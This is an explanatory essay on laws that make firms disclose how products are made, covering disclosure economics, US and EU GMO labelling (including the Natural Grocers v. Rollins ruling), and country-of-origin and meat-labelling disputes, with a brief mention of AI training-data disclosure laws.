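# Rules that make firms disclose how products are made, and what they teach about AI

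## What is a process disclosure rule, and why do firms resist it?

A process disclosure rule is a law that requires a firm to state how, where or from what it made a product. Most product law is about the finished product, such as how much it weighs, what it contains and whether it can hurt the buyer. The law professor Kysar found in *Preferences for Processes* (2004) that, with very few exceptions, manufacturers in the United States had to disclose only facts about the product itself. The most prominent exception was the duty to mark imported goods with their country of origin.

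Similar rules have followed. The US bioengineered food standard makes food companies disclose when a product contains genetically modified (GM) ingredients. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, makes companies listed in the US report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Legislators have recently written similar rules for artificial intelligence. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires the same from makers of general-purpose models. Some newer laws also cover how developers release, monitor and safeguard a model after training.

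Kysar defines process information as any social, economic or environmental circumstance that contributed to a product but need not show up in it. For a can of soybean oil, this includes which seed the farmer planted, what the harvest workers were paid, and which mine supplied the tin that coats the can. Two cans could differ on all of these without the cook noticing. Calories, fat content and the date the oil will go rancid are facts about the oil itself, which a chemist could establish by testing it.

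The line between facts about a product and facts about how it was made is not always clear. One shopper avoids GM soybeans because she worries that the oil will harm her health, which is a concern about the product. Another worries about what the crop does to insects and neighbouring plants, which is a concern about the process. Regulators also mix the two. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that sellers must disclose the irradiation of food, which is clearly a production step, because irradiation might alter physical properties such as shelf life or nutrient content.

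### What a buyer can check

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson proposed the original scheme in 1970, which separated search goods from experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates it with clothes, a search good that a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, an experience good that she has to drink first. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. These qualities make fraud easier, because a buyer who cannot judge what she received cannot punish a seller who cheated her.

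The can of oil has all of these. The cook sees the size and price on the shelf. When she uses the oil, she learns its taste and how it behaves in a hot pan. She cannot learn about the seed, the wages or the mine, however many cans she uses. These are credence attributes, which buyers cannot check even after using the product.

Some credence attributes concern the product itself rather than how it was made. A cook can't verify the vitamin E content of the oil, but a laboratory can, so a regulator who doubts the label can buy a can and have it tested. Production facts are often not detectable, meaning that no test of the finished product can reveal them. Wages are never detectable, and whether the seed is detectable depends on how much the refinery has removed from the oil.

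### Why silence should not last

If buyers care about the seed, mills may disclose it without a law. A mill whose seed appeals to buyers will disclose it on the can, mills with slightly less appealing seed will then have to disclose theirs, and buyers will assume the worst of any mill that doesn't. Economists call this prediction unravelling.

Suppose five mills sell soybean oils that cook identically but are pressed from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent unmodified beans. Buyers would pay $4.00 for a can made entirely from GM beans and a cent more for each percentage point of unmodified beans, up to $5.00. Each mill knows its own percentage, while buyers know the five percentages but not which mill has which. A mill may stay silent but may not lie.

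| Mills still silent | Average value of a silent can | Mills that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | $4.50 | 75% and 100% |
| 0, 25, 50% | $4.25 | 50% |
| 0, 25% | $4.125 | 25% |
| 0% | $4.00 | none |

If no mill discloses its figures, every can sells for the average price, $4.50. The two best mills can get $4.75 and $5.00 by printing their figures, so they do. The average for the remaining mills then falls, which gives the middle mill a reason to disclose, and this continues until only the worst mill is silent. Buyers can then infer from its silence that its figures are the worst.

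The theory dates from 1981. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* illustrates it with boxes of apples. Buyers know only that a box may hold up to a hundred apples, while the seller knows the true number. If he states that there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying so. They assume that a box with no statement is empty. Grossman found it remarkable that even a monopolist with no repeat customers and no honest rivals would disclose the number. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who holds several facts about his product and may conceal any of them but misreport none. The buyer does best to be extremely sceptical, and the salesman then does best to reveal everything that matters to the purchase.

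### Why it lasts anyway

Few of the conditions behind this result hold when the fact concerns how a product was made. The first problem is lying. Grossman assumes that a seller can make only statements that anyone can check afterwards at no cost, as a buyer can by opening a box and counting what is inside. But opening a can of refined oil doesn't show which seeds went into it. If a mill at 0 per cent can print "100 per cent" without being contradicted, buyers have no reason to pay extra for the honest mill's label, and the mills at the top of the table can't set themselves apart by disclosing.

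Grossman offers the warranty as a substitute when quality is too costly to prove. A car maker who cannot demonstrate that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars will find that promise expensive. But a warranty requires some event after the sale that distinguishes good products from bad ones. Oil from GM beans fries exactly as other oil does, so the seller has no such event to base a warranty on.

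Unravelling also requires sceptical buyers to detect that a seller is withholding something, a condition Milgrom makes explicit. Shoppers who have never wondered about soybean seed won't detect it. Kysar thinks it likely that American shoppers, told nothing, assumed their food was not genetically engineered. If so, they assumed the best about an unlabelled can, when unravelling requires them to assume the worst, and the mill at 0 per cent sells its oil for $5.00. Milgrom also considers buyers who can absorb fewer facts than the seller has. The seller reports the most favourable few, and the buyers infer only that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A mill can therefore fill a can's small label with true, favourable facts about cholesterol and leave out the seed.

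Some firms do not know how their ingredients were produced. Grossman's seller knows how many apples he is selling, but a refinery may buy beans that were mixed as they passed through several owners and silos, and have no idea what seed they grew from. That refinery is not hiding anything, but a buyer cannot distinguish it from one that knows and would prefer not to say. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer cannot verify how much the salesman knows, but did not explore it. The case matters a lot for legislation, because a rule that punishes firms only for hiding known facts gives them a reason not to find out.

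Finding out also costs money, which quickly limits disclosure among the five mills. If proof costs 30 cents a can and no mill has yet disclosed, only the two best mills end up doing so, and the other three keep selling at a shared price of $4.25. At 70 cents, no mill discloses. Grossman accepts that when disclosure costs more than the gap in value between the best and worst products, and no warranty can replace it, all sellers look alike and the "lemons" problem returns, in which sellers of good products cannot get a higher price for them.

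This is the economic case for mandatory disclosure, though a mandate solves only part of the problem. A law can force every mill to disclose something, which helps shoppers who would not have noticed that the information was missing. But it does not make the disclosures verifiable or give the refinery information it never had.

### The firm's reasons

The most obvious reason firms resist disclosure is fear of stigma. In the example, the mill at 0 per cent sells its product for $4.50 a can when no mill discloses and $4.00 once buyers know the facts, so disclosure would lose it 50 cents a can. Firms also fear that a label will look like a warning whatever its wording. Sometimes the law has required an actual warning. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, goods made with certain ozone-depleting chemicals had to carry the word "Warning", followed by a statement that the substance harms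 public health and the environment. Legal scholars have described how a few vocal activists can set off a fear that then reinforces itself, and a company that has watched this happen to a competitor's product is unlikely to disclose voluntarily.

Firms also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which are business information that is valuable because it is secret and that the law protects. A refinery's list of suppliers, the prices it pays them and the way it blends their beans could all help a rival. Kysar points out an awkwardness in the case of GM crops. The developer claims enough novelty to earn intellectual property protection, while the food regulator treats the crop as "substantially equivalent" to the old one. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a plant may carry one new gene and still give the same oil. But a firm can treat its process as important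 when it claims intellectual property, even though the food regulator gives that process no weight.

Firms also resist disclosure because plaintiffs can quote any statement about production in a lawsuit. After Nike spoke publicly about its labour practices, a Californian named Kasky sued under the state's consumer protection law, contending that shoppers relied on such statements when they bought. Nike answered that its statements were part of a moral debate and affected purchases only secondarily, if at all. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2003 without settling the matter. Justice Breyer, dissenting from the dismissal, worried about "a purely ideological plaintiff" waging a political battle through the courts. A company lawyer could conclude from the case that the company should publish nothing.

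Tracing also costs money. In 2001 the FDA issued draft guidance that expected companies advertising food as free of genetic engineering to back the claim with measures such as validated tests, special handling, segregation, record-keeping or affidavits from farmers and processors. For soybean oil, that can mean separate trucks and silos and a cleaned press. It also means a chain of custody, the records that follow a material from its source through each owner to the final product. The mill that avoids engineered soybeans bears the expense, though a sensible designer would place it on the mill that uses them.

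Finally, many firms believe that the information misleads consumers, and there is no need to doubt their sincerity. In one American survey, only 44 per cent of respondents rejected the false statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Firms argue that such a public will take a "GM" label on a can of oil to mean that the oil itself is different. The worry has some force, but ignorance explains less of the opposition to biotechnology than firms suppose. In a study that Kysar cites, differences in public knowledge accounted for under seven per cent of the variation between countries in opinion on biotechnology. Outsiders find it hard to tell firms' motives apart, because a company that fears stigma has a strong incentive to talk about trade secrets or confused shoppers instead.

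### Should the law treat identical products alike?

The principled objection to process labels is that products with the same properties deserve the same treatment. Kysar calls this the process/product distinction and traces it through several fields of law. In 1918 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate shipment of goods made by child labour because the goods themselves were harmless; it overruled the decision in 1941. In 1991 a General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) panel ruled for Mexico against an American ban on tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, reasoning that fishing methods "could not possibly affect tuna as a product". Member states never adopted the panel's report, but Howse and Regan, who dispute its reasoning, note that trade lawyers still came to treat the distinction as settled law. In 1992 the FDA applied the same reasoning to food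 and declined to make sellers disclose genetic engineering. It kept that position even after most of the comments it received on labelling asked for mandatory disclosure.

The principle rests on two fears. The first is that buyers may judge badly because they know little about farming or factories and cannot see the trade-offs. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati argued that the threat of a ban on goods made by children led textile employers to dismiss girls, whose destitute parents then often forced them into prostitution. The second is that interested parties may present protectionism as a matter of conscience. Germany once granted a tariff cut for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level, with a month's grazing each year above 800 metres, a description that fit Swiss cattle. A government that can tax or label soybean oil by how farmers grew the beans can similarly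 choose criteria that favour particular growers.

Kysar accepts that both dangers are real but denies that they justify ignoring production altogether. He argues that people have several good reasons to care how others make things. Some want to change the practice. From 1898 to 1918 the National Consumers' League ran a White Label for garments made without child labour or overtime, and at its height it certified sixty producers. When buyers have this aim, the accuracy of their beliefs matters, and critics can fairly challenge them on it. But regulators can miss things too. The US divides oversight of GM crops among its environmental, food and agriculture agencies, so each might approve a soybean on its own criteria even though anyone who weighed everything together would reject it. Despite their ignorance, shoppers are in some sense the only people deciding on the product as a whole.

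Other reasons for caring how a product was made do not depend on consequences. A purchase can express a view on a public question, or it can be a matter of personal conduct. Someone who keeps kosher is not trying to reform the food industry, and someone who refuses chocolate that may have been produced by enslaved children may know that the trade will continue without her. Kysar borrows an example from two other writers, in which a stolen slice of apple pie is not the same thing as an identical slice received as a gift. Market liberals ordinarily don't judge people's tastes, and he sees no reason to treat a preference about production differently. He does exclude some preferences, such as refusing goods because of the maker's race, but argues that the problem with them is the racism, not the interest in production.

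He also answers regulators who say that few shoppers ask about seed. He argues that what people want depends on what they know, so regulators cannot justify keeping production out of sight by pointing to the indifference that results.

This seems right, and it shows that an interest in how products are made is legitimate. But Kysar mostly doesn't address whether labels work, including the risk that manipulative claims would destroy buyers' trust in honest ones. By then the European Union had already chosen to require disclosure. Under rules it adopted in 2003, vegetable oil with more than 0.9 per cent GM ingredients must carry a label, and firms must keep records that let inspectors trace the ingredients back along the supply chain, since the label's reliability depends on those records.

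## What happens when a GMO label depends on what a laboratory can detect?

In Europe, oil made from genetically modified beans must be labeled however it is refined. In the United States, the label depends instead on what the food contains. Congress passed the first federal law requiring disclosure of genetic engineering in food in 2016. Vermont, Connecticut and Maine had already passed their own laws, and other states were planning to follow, according to Neeley's *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028*. The federal law replaced the state laws with a single national standard. It covers food that "contains" genetic material modified by recombinant DNA techniques, if conventional breeding could not have produced the change and it does not occur in nature.

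### Who must label, and how

The US Department of Agriculture's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), which implements the law, makes whoever labels food for retail sale responsible for disclosure. That is usually the manufacturer or importer, or the shop itself for food that it packages or sells from a bin. Compliance became mandatory on 1 January 2022. Restaurants are exempt, as are manufacturers with annual receipts below $2.5 million, who make up 74 per cent of food manufacturers but only 4 per cent of products. A canned stew with more pork than any other ingredient also needs no label, even if its sweet corn is bioengineered, because it falls under older meat inspection law. Eggs and meat do not count as bioengineered merely because the animal ate engineered feed.

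USDA keeps a list of foods that exist in bioengineered form to help firms work out what they are selling. The 2018 list had thirteen entries, including corn, canola, sugar beet and soybean. A firm that uses a listed crop must keep records of it, and must label the food unless the records show that it is not bioengineered. USDA acknowledged that some firms would label food without being certain that it was engineered, and preferred to err towards disclosure. This partly solves the problem of the refinery that does not know what seed its beans grew from, because a firm that cannot tell whether a listed crop is bioengineered must label the food. A firm must label an unlisted food only if it actually knows that the food is bioengineered.

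Pollen drifts between fields, and the same trucks and silos carry both kinds of crop. The rule therefore allows up to 5 per cent of each ingredient to be bioengineered without a label if the presence is inadvertent or technically unavoidable, but it makes no such allowance for deliberate use. USDA considered the European figure of 0.9 per cent and rejected it as too burdensome for farmers and processors.

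The law let manufacturers choose between printed text, a symbol and an electronic link, and USDA added a text-message option. The symbol is a green-edged circle containing the word "bioengineered". A package with a QR code carries the words "Scan here for more food information" and a telephone number. Those words do not mention genetic engineering, so a shopper who wants to know about it has no reason to scan the code unless she already suspects that it leads to that information.

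### From a modified bean to an unlabelled bottle

More than nine in ten American soybean acres are planted with engineered varieties. At harvest, a laboratory can easily identify these beans by grinding up a sample and running a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. If the inserted gene is present, the test detects it.

The beans then go to a crushing plant, where solvent draws out the crude oil. Most of the DNA stays behind in the meal, and refining reduces what remains in the oil. In degumming, the refiner adds water or acid to separate out gums, along with other impurities. Alkali then removes free fatty acids, clay removes pigments, and high-temperature steam removes odours. Researchers in one study that USDA cites observed the DNA degrading during degumming and concluded that this step mattered most. In the Pauli study,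 which USDA also cites, researchers tested 55 common foodstuffs and extracted some DNA from most of them but none from refined sugar or oil.

One study did detect modified DNA in refined soybean oil, and USDA said differences in refining might explain the result. Cold pressing is unlikely to remove all of the modified DNA, so oil from the same field could need a label if it is cold-pressed but not if it is refined.

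The bottler can leave the label off if it has records showing that the beans were not bioengineered, that a test of the food found no modified genetic material, or that the oil went through a refining process "validated" to make such material undetectable. Most large refiners would choose validation. If a laboratory tests oil from the process and finds no such material, the refiner can use the same process indefinitely without testing again, provided it makes no significant changes and keeps the records. The bottler may voluntarily state that the oil is "derived from bioengineering". George Kimbrell, the lawyer who led the later case against the rule, told Food Dive, a trade news site, that only a minority of companies had used the label voluntarily.

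Whether a laboratory finds anything depends on its method. To use invented numbers, suppose a gram of oil holds four fragments of the modified gene. A method that cannot reliably detect fewer than ten fragments per gram will give a negative result, while one that can detect as few as two will give a positive result. USDA required tests to be "sufficiently sensitive" but set no figure, and its guidance on testing methods tells firms to use their "best discretion" in selecting a method. So a firm that would rather not label its oil chooses the test that determines whether it has to.

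The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026) estimates that about 70 per cent of all GM food ingredients escaped disclosure in this way. The Center is an advocacy group that led the lawsuit, and its estimate is of ingredients rather than sales. But the exclusion was clearly large, since USDA itself expected refined beet sugar, high fructose corn syrup and degummed vegetable oil to need no label, and these are among the main forms in which Americans eat engineered crops.

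### Audits without fines

If a bottler leaves off the label without having validated anything, USDA learns of it mainly through complaints. Under the enforcement rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, anyone may file a complaint, and USDA decides whether there are reasonable grounds to investigate. It can then audit the firm's records, which the firm normally has five business days to produce. Inspectors give at least three business days' notice before a visit. A firm that disputes the findings has 30 days to ask for a hearing. At the end, USDA publishes a summary of the results.

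USDA has few ways to enforce the disclosure rule. The statute prohibits "knowingly" failing to disclose, but it authorises no civil penalties and expressly bars USDA from recalling food over a missing label. If a firm refuses to open its books, USDA publishes a finding that the firm refused and that USDA could not confirm its compliance. Some commenters on the draft rule asked for heavy fines, which USDA had no authority to impose. The law preserves remedies under other state and federal law, so a private lawsuit over a deceptive package remains possible.

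Publicity is a weak sanction for this kind of offence, because most shoppers will learn of a violation only if a newspaper or a retailer notices the summary.

### The case for a detectability test

USDA's main argument was that Congress had written "contains", and in its view a food in which nobody can find modified genetic material does not contain any. The agency reached that position after some hesitation, since its general counsel had earlier signed a letter favouring a broader reading. USDA also wanted to keep down costs that the food industry might pass on to shoppers, and it noted that Australia, Brazil, Japan, Israel, New Zealand and South Korea exempt refined sugar and oil from their labelling rules.

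Industry commenters drew the distinction Kysar describes between process and product, arguing that the rule governs the food and not the plant it came from. Refined beet sugar is 99.9 per cent sucrose whether or not the beets were genetically modified. The argument is strongest for people worried about eating modified DNA, because they have no reason to fear the sugar.

Opponents replied that most people who want the label want to know about farming. The Center for Food Safety's chief complaint is that engineered crops increase pesticide use, and refining the oil doesn't change what a farmer sprayed on the field. Some commenters argued that a label triggered by DNA could itself mislead, because labeling only the foods that still contain modified DNA could lead shoppers to think the DNA is dangerous, an impression USDA said it wanted to avoid. Others warned that as tests improved, an oil's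 legal status could change even if the refiner made it the same way. Farmers who grow unmodified crops objected that the exclusion hid one of the differences their customers pay extra for.

Natural Grocers, a chain with 162 stores in 20 states, promises customers that it will avoid genetically engineered products, which it takes to include refined oil from engineered beans. Because bottles of this oil carried no label, the chain had to pay to identify them itself.

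USDA enforces this standard through records, and even the exemption depends on a refiner's file. A rule based on the origin of the beans would need much the same kind of file, so a detectability test probably does little to make enforcement easier. The grain trade already keeps such records. As USDA described it, companies test raw crops, where DNA is intact, and then use records to track each lot instead of testing it again after processing. For soybeans, the rule also treats missing records as grounds for a label, so leaving the label off takes more paperwork than printing it. The statute's wording was therefore a much better defence of the exclusion than any difficulty in tracing beans.

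### Not detected and not present

In July 2020, Natural Grocers, the Center for Food Safety, and other retailers and campaign groups sued USDA. Farm and sugar-beet associations joined the case on USDA's side. A federal district court in California upheld the exclusion of refined foods in 2022, and the plaintiffs appealed.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (31 October 2025). The court started from the dictionary definition of "contain," which is to have within, and reasoned that whether a substance is present is a different question from whether a particular method can detect it. USDA argued that the law does not require certainty, so a firm that shows by the usual standard of proof that the material is undetectable has shown, for legal purposes, that it is absent.

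The judges answered this from USDA's own rule, which required "sufficiently sensitive" tests and so implied that an insensitive test can miss material that is really there. USDA had also written that if a better test appeared, food that had been exempt would need a label. The validation option made matters worse, because its text let a refiner keep using an approved process as long as the process stayed the same, even after newer tests could find modified DNA in the oil. USDA told the court that firms would generally have to adopt the better tests, but it could not point to any words in the rule that required this.

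The plaintiffs also wanted the court to order labels on all refined foods made from engineered crops, but the court refused. The statute tells USDA to determine "the amounts of a bioengineered substance" that make a food bioengineered. The court reasoned that USDA could use this power to set a minimum, even at the detection limit of a specified test. Oil below that limit would still be bioengineered under the statute's broad definition but would need no label. However, USDA had not relied on this power when it excluded refined foods, and a court may uphold an agency's discretionary choice only on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

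This makes the ruling narrower than its most quotable lines suggest. USDA may no longer treat a negative test as proof of absence, but it may openly decide that traces below a stated level do not matter. The change could still be useful, because a stated level would apply to every refiner, be open to public comment, and take the choice of test sensitivity away from firms.

The court also upheld the requirement to use the word "bioengineered". The plaintiffs argued that shoppers know "GMO" better, and USDA agreed. But "GMO" and other familiar terms might cover techniques outside the statute's definition, and the judges thought it reasonable to prefer the word Congress had used.

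### The QR code

Congress had doubts about electronic disclosure, so the 2016 law ordered a study of whether shoppers could use it and required USDA to provide "additional and comparable options" if they could not. Deloitte did the study, and USDA concluded from it that shoppers would not have sufficient access under ordinary shopping conditions. USDA still let companies comply with a QR code alone, saying that the statute left it no choice, and offered text messages as another option for manufacturers.

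The district court held in 2022 that this was unlawful. The additional options were meant to fix the electronic disclosure, and the statute did not allow a freestanding fourth form. But the court left both provisions in force while USDA reconsidered, to avoid disrupting the food industry. USDA did not appeal the finding of illegality, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide only whether the provisions should stay in force in the meantime, and it held that they should not. Tens of thousands of products already carried digital links by 2018, and changing labels takes time, but a delayed end date would give firms that time.

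### What applies from 2028

On 3 August 2026, the district court ordered that the detectability exclusion, the QR-code option and the text-message option be void from 1 January 2028. Both sides had accepted that date for the exclusion, as the National Law Review reported in July, but USDA wanted to keep the digital options until 2029. The court refused because it thought the extra year would have much the same effect as leaving the unlawful provisions in place, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026), a law firm's advice to food companies.

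USDA plans to replace parts of its bioengineered food labeling rule in two stages. According to *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline* (2026), by Begley and Schultz of the law firm Wiley, a proposal on the definition of bioengineered food was due in summer 2026, and one on digital disclosure is due in spring 2027. By 26 August 2026, according to Haynes Boone, USDA had not yet sent the first proposal to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews draft rules. The existing rule stays in force until the end of 2027.

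If no replacement is ready by then, companies will have to use printed text or the symbol, and the statute's own definition will apply with no detectability threshold. That does not fully settle whether refined oil needs a label, because the requirement will still depend on whether the oil contains modified genetic material, and a refiner might argue that its oil has none. Haynes Boone tells clients only that such products "may need" a label. Many bottlers would probably print one, because otherwise they would have to prove that oil made from modified beans contains no modified genetic material.

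### The European paper trail

The European Union avoids this question by basing its labels on origin. Regulation 1829/2003 requires a label on food that contains, consists of or is produced from genetically modified organisms, even if no DNA or protein from the modification is detectable in the final product. Refined oil from engineered soybeans, for example, must be labelled "produced from genetically modified soya". Each ingredient may contain up to 0.9 per cent genetically modified material without a label, but only if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable and the firm can show that it took steps to avoid it.

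The two systems treat the same shelf of food differently.

| Food | US rule in force until 2028 | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refined oil from GM soybeans | No label, with records of validated refining | Label |
| Cold-pressed oil from the same beans | Label, unless a test finds no modified DNA | Label |
| Tofu from GM soybeans | Label | Label |
| Tofu from ordinary beans with 3% accidental GM content | No label | Label |
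| Eggs from hens fed GM soybeans | No label | No label |

Regulation 1830/2003 requires firms to pass information about GMOs down the supply chain in writing. When a cargo of American soybeans arrives in Rotterdam, for example, the importer must tell its buyer that the cargo contains GMOs and list the unique code of each engineered variety in the mixture. The buyer, a crushing plant, presses the beans into oil. Because the oil is not a living organism, the crusher doesn't have to pass on the variety codes, but it must tell the refiner in writing that the oil was produced from GMOs. The refiner tells the bottler, and the bottler prints the label. Each firm keeps these statements, and records of its suppliers and buyers, for five years. An inspector who doubts a label can therefore trace the oil back, sale by sale, to the whole beans.

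Laboratories can test the beans themselves. A company that wants EU approval for an engineered crop must supply a method for detecting it, which an EU reference laboratory validates. Inspectors can sample the cargo at the port and compare the result with the importer's statement. Records then link that result to later products in which a test would find nothing.

The system's weakest part is that it documents only GM goods. Nobody has to certify that a cargo is conventional, so missing paperwork normally means the beans are conventional. If the crusher forgets the statement, or leaves it out to get a better price, the refiner and the bottler may sell the oil without a label in good faith. The American rules on missing records are stricter, at least for crops on USDA's list.

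Fraud is also easier once the beans are crushed. A refiner with one tank of each kind of oil can sell some of the GM oil as conventional, and no test of the bottled oil will detect it. An inspector would have to check whether the firm sold more conventional oil than it bought. Oil that arrives in Europe already refined is even harder to check, because the beans never pass through a European port and inspectors have to rely on a foreign crusher's word.

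Honest records can also be wrong. In 2006 US authorities announced that traces of LibertyLink 601, an experimental engineered rice not approved for sale, had got into the commercial long-grain supply. The traders' documents didn't mention it because the traders didn't know. Testing the grain revealed the problem, and the EU then required test certificates for American long-grain rice. If the rice had reached Europe only as a highly refined ingredient, the error might have gone unnoticed.

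### Gene-edited plants

Neither tests nor records work well for some gene-edited plants. An editing tool such as CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair can leave a change of only a letter or two, which could also arise by chance or through ordinary breeding. A laboratory that knows where to look can find the change but cannot tell what caused it, so an inspector at the port could not check the importer's statement even with whole beans to test.

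The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2018 that plants made with new techniques of this kind fell under the GMO rules. That left national authorities with a labelling duty they could not reliably enforce. The European Commission proposed a separate regime in 2023, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text. It creates a first category for plants with a limited number of small changes of kinds that conventional breeding could also produce, and treats these plants largely as conventional. Food made from them needs no GMO label, but the seed must be labelled, and a public register is to list the plants. Parliament had voted in 2024 to require labels on the food as well, but gave this up in the negotiations.

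Detectability was not the only consideration. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide stay outside the first category no matter how small the change, so they keep the GMO label. For those plants, the label may have to be based on records alone.

American law has a similar effect, but through its definition of bioengineered food, which excludes genetic changes that conventional breeding could have produced. USDA declined to rule on particular techniques and left them to later reviews of its list of bioengineered foods. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* reports that many groups interpret the standard as not covering gene-edited food.

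Edited crops could still be traced through paperwork in Europe, starting with the label on the seed bag. But the agreed text does not require anyone to pass that information on to the miller or the shopper. Organic growers will have to keep the records themselves, because their rules will still forbid edited plants.

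## How do firms get round country-of-origin rules, and what catches them?

An inspector who doubts the paperwork on a cargo of soybeans can test the beans, but no test can establish the origin of a power supply, because its parts may come from several countries and its origin is a legal conclusion about where enough of the work took place. The US has required imports to be marked with their origin since 1890. Customs officials also use a product's origin to decide what duty the importer owes, so the decision may be worth a lot of money to a firm.

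### How a product gets its country

A crop comes from the country where it grew. Under US law, a product processed in more than one country comes from the one where it last went through a "substantial transformation", which means processing that gave it a new name, character or use. Milling turns wheat into flour, so flour that an Ohio mill grinds from Canadian wheat is American. A Chinese shirt that workers iron and pack in Vietnam is still Chinese.

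Assembly is harder to judge. U.S. Customs and Border Protection, which applies the test, looks at where the components came from and how much processing took place in each country. It may also consider the workers' skill, testing after assembly and spending on design. The agency's *Country of Origin of Printed Circuit Board Assemblies* (2026) adds that no single factor is decisive and that simple assembly is generally not enough to meet the test.

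A dispute over backup power supplies, which keep computers running in a power cut, shows that a small difference between products can change their country of origin. Cyber Power imported five models and said that it assembled, connected and tested all of them at its factory in the Philippines, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Slip Op. 22-17*. For one model, the CP600LCDa, the company also said that the printed circuit board came from the Philippines, though other components were Chinese. In February 2023 the court held that this model was Philippine and the other four were Chinese, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2023).

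The government had asked the court to decide each product's origin by its circuit board, as the essential component. The court refused and kept to the test of name, character or use, but its answer for each model still matched what Cyber Power had said about the board. Two similar models from the same factory could therefore have different countries of origin.

Importers can plan around country-of-origin rules by describing a production process to customs and getting a binding ruling on it, and some submit more than one version. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of Air Purifiers; Substantial Transformation* refers to an earlier ruling in which a purifier was Vietnamese or Chinese depending on the manufacturing scenario. This is legal, and it encourages a firm to move just enough work out of China to change the product's official origin.

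Customs has tried to limit this by ruling that assembly alone does not transform parts that already had a predetermined use. Customs Law's *Volvo, Substantial Transformation and Proof of Life* (2019), a customs lawyer's commentary, objects that most assembled products would fail this test, because modern factories mostly put together parts made for the purpose. A product can also have different origins for different legal purposes. KPMG (2020) gave the example of an electric motor assembled in Mexico from Chinese parts, which could be Mexican for its label under the North American trade rules of the time and Chinese for tariffs.

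### Meat labels

Slaughter counts as a substantial transformation, so a steer born in Alberta and slaughtered in Nebraska yields American beef for customs purposes. American ranchers wanted shoppers to know which beef came from imported cattle. Congress ordered origin labels for meat in 2002, then delayed them and amended the law in 2008. A rule took effect that year, and USDA finalised it in 2009. It required shops to label beef and pork according to where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered.

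Steak from the Alberta steer could be labelled "Product of the United States and Canada". So could steak from an entirely American steer if the plant processed both on the same day, because the rule let packers mix the meat and put the same label on all of it. Restaurants, small shops and specialist butchers did not have to label anything, and processed meat such as bacon was exempt. But a rancher does not know whether a calf will end up as supermarket steak or a restaurant burger, so producers had to keep records on every calf.

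Canada and Mexico complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the US meat-labelling rule. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids product rules that treat imports less favourably than similar domestic goods, unless the harm to imports comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Packers that bought Canadian cattle had to track them separately, which they could avoid by buying only American cattle. In 2012 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, found that the rule failed the test. Mondaq (2012), a legal news service, reported that the judges thought the record-keeping burden on producers was out of proportion to what the labels told shoppers.

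The Congressional Research Service's *Country-of-Origin Labeling for Foods and the WTO Trade Dispute on Meat Labeling* reports that the United States won on another issue when the Appellate Body reversed a finding that the labels did not fulfil their purpose of informing consumers. The US government welcomed this as support for its right to require origin labels.

USDA could therefore comply either by asking producers for fewer records or by making shops pass on more of what the records contained. It chose the second. From 2013 the label had to show where each production step took place, so meat from the Alberta steer was labelled "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States", and packers could no longer mix muscle cuts from animals of different origins. This answered the complaint that labels were vague, but packers who used foreign cattle now had to keep the meat apart all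 the way through the plant.

Canada and Mexico went back to the WTO and won again in May 2015. The WTO summary of the ruling cites the heavier record-keeping and the potential for inaccurate labels. Beef from a steer that had spent months on Canadian pasture could still be labelled "Raised in the United States", because the rule often let labels leave out time spent abroad. The exemptions also remained, and the WTO panel estimated that more than half of the beef cuts and more than four-fifths of the pork cuts Americans ate came with no origin information.

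In December 2015 a WTO arbitrator authorised Canada to retaliate against about C$1.05 billion of trade a year and Mexico against about $228 million. The threat of tariffs on unrelated exporters led Congress to repeal the labelling requirement for beef and pork within two weeks. Chicken, lamb, fish and fresh produce kept their labels. Meat companies had also challenged the rule in an American court on free speech grounds and lost.

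Like the judges, the USTR (2015), which represents the United States in trade disputes, said the original fault was that the 2009 rule made producers throughout the supply chain collect information that retailers did not have to print. A broader rule with fewer exemptions might have survived, but it would have imposed much higher costs on restaurants and meat processors, which Congress had chosen to spare.

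### Can trade law take production into account?

The meat dispute concerned a label, but governments also ban or tax goods because of how they were made, and trade lawyers have argued for decades about whether trade law allows this. The answer depends largely on which article of the GATT, the treaty behind the tuna ruling, applies. Article III lets a country regulate freely inside its borders provided it treats imports no worse than "like" domestic products. Article XI prohibits import bans. Article XX can excuse a measure that breaks either rule, for instance because it conserves natural resources.

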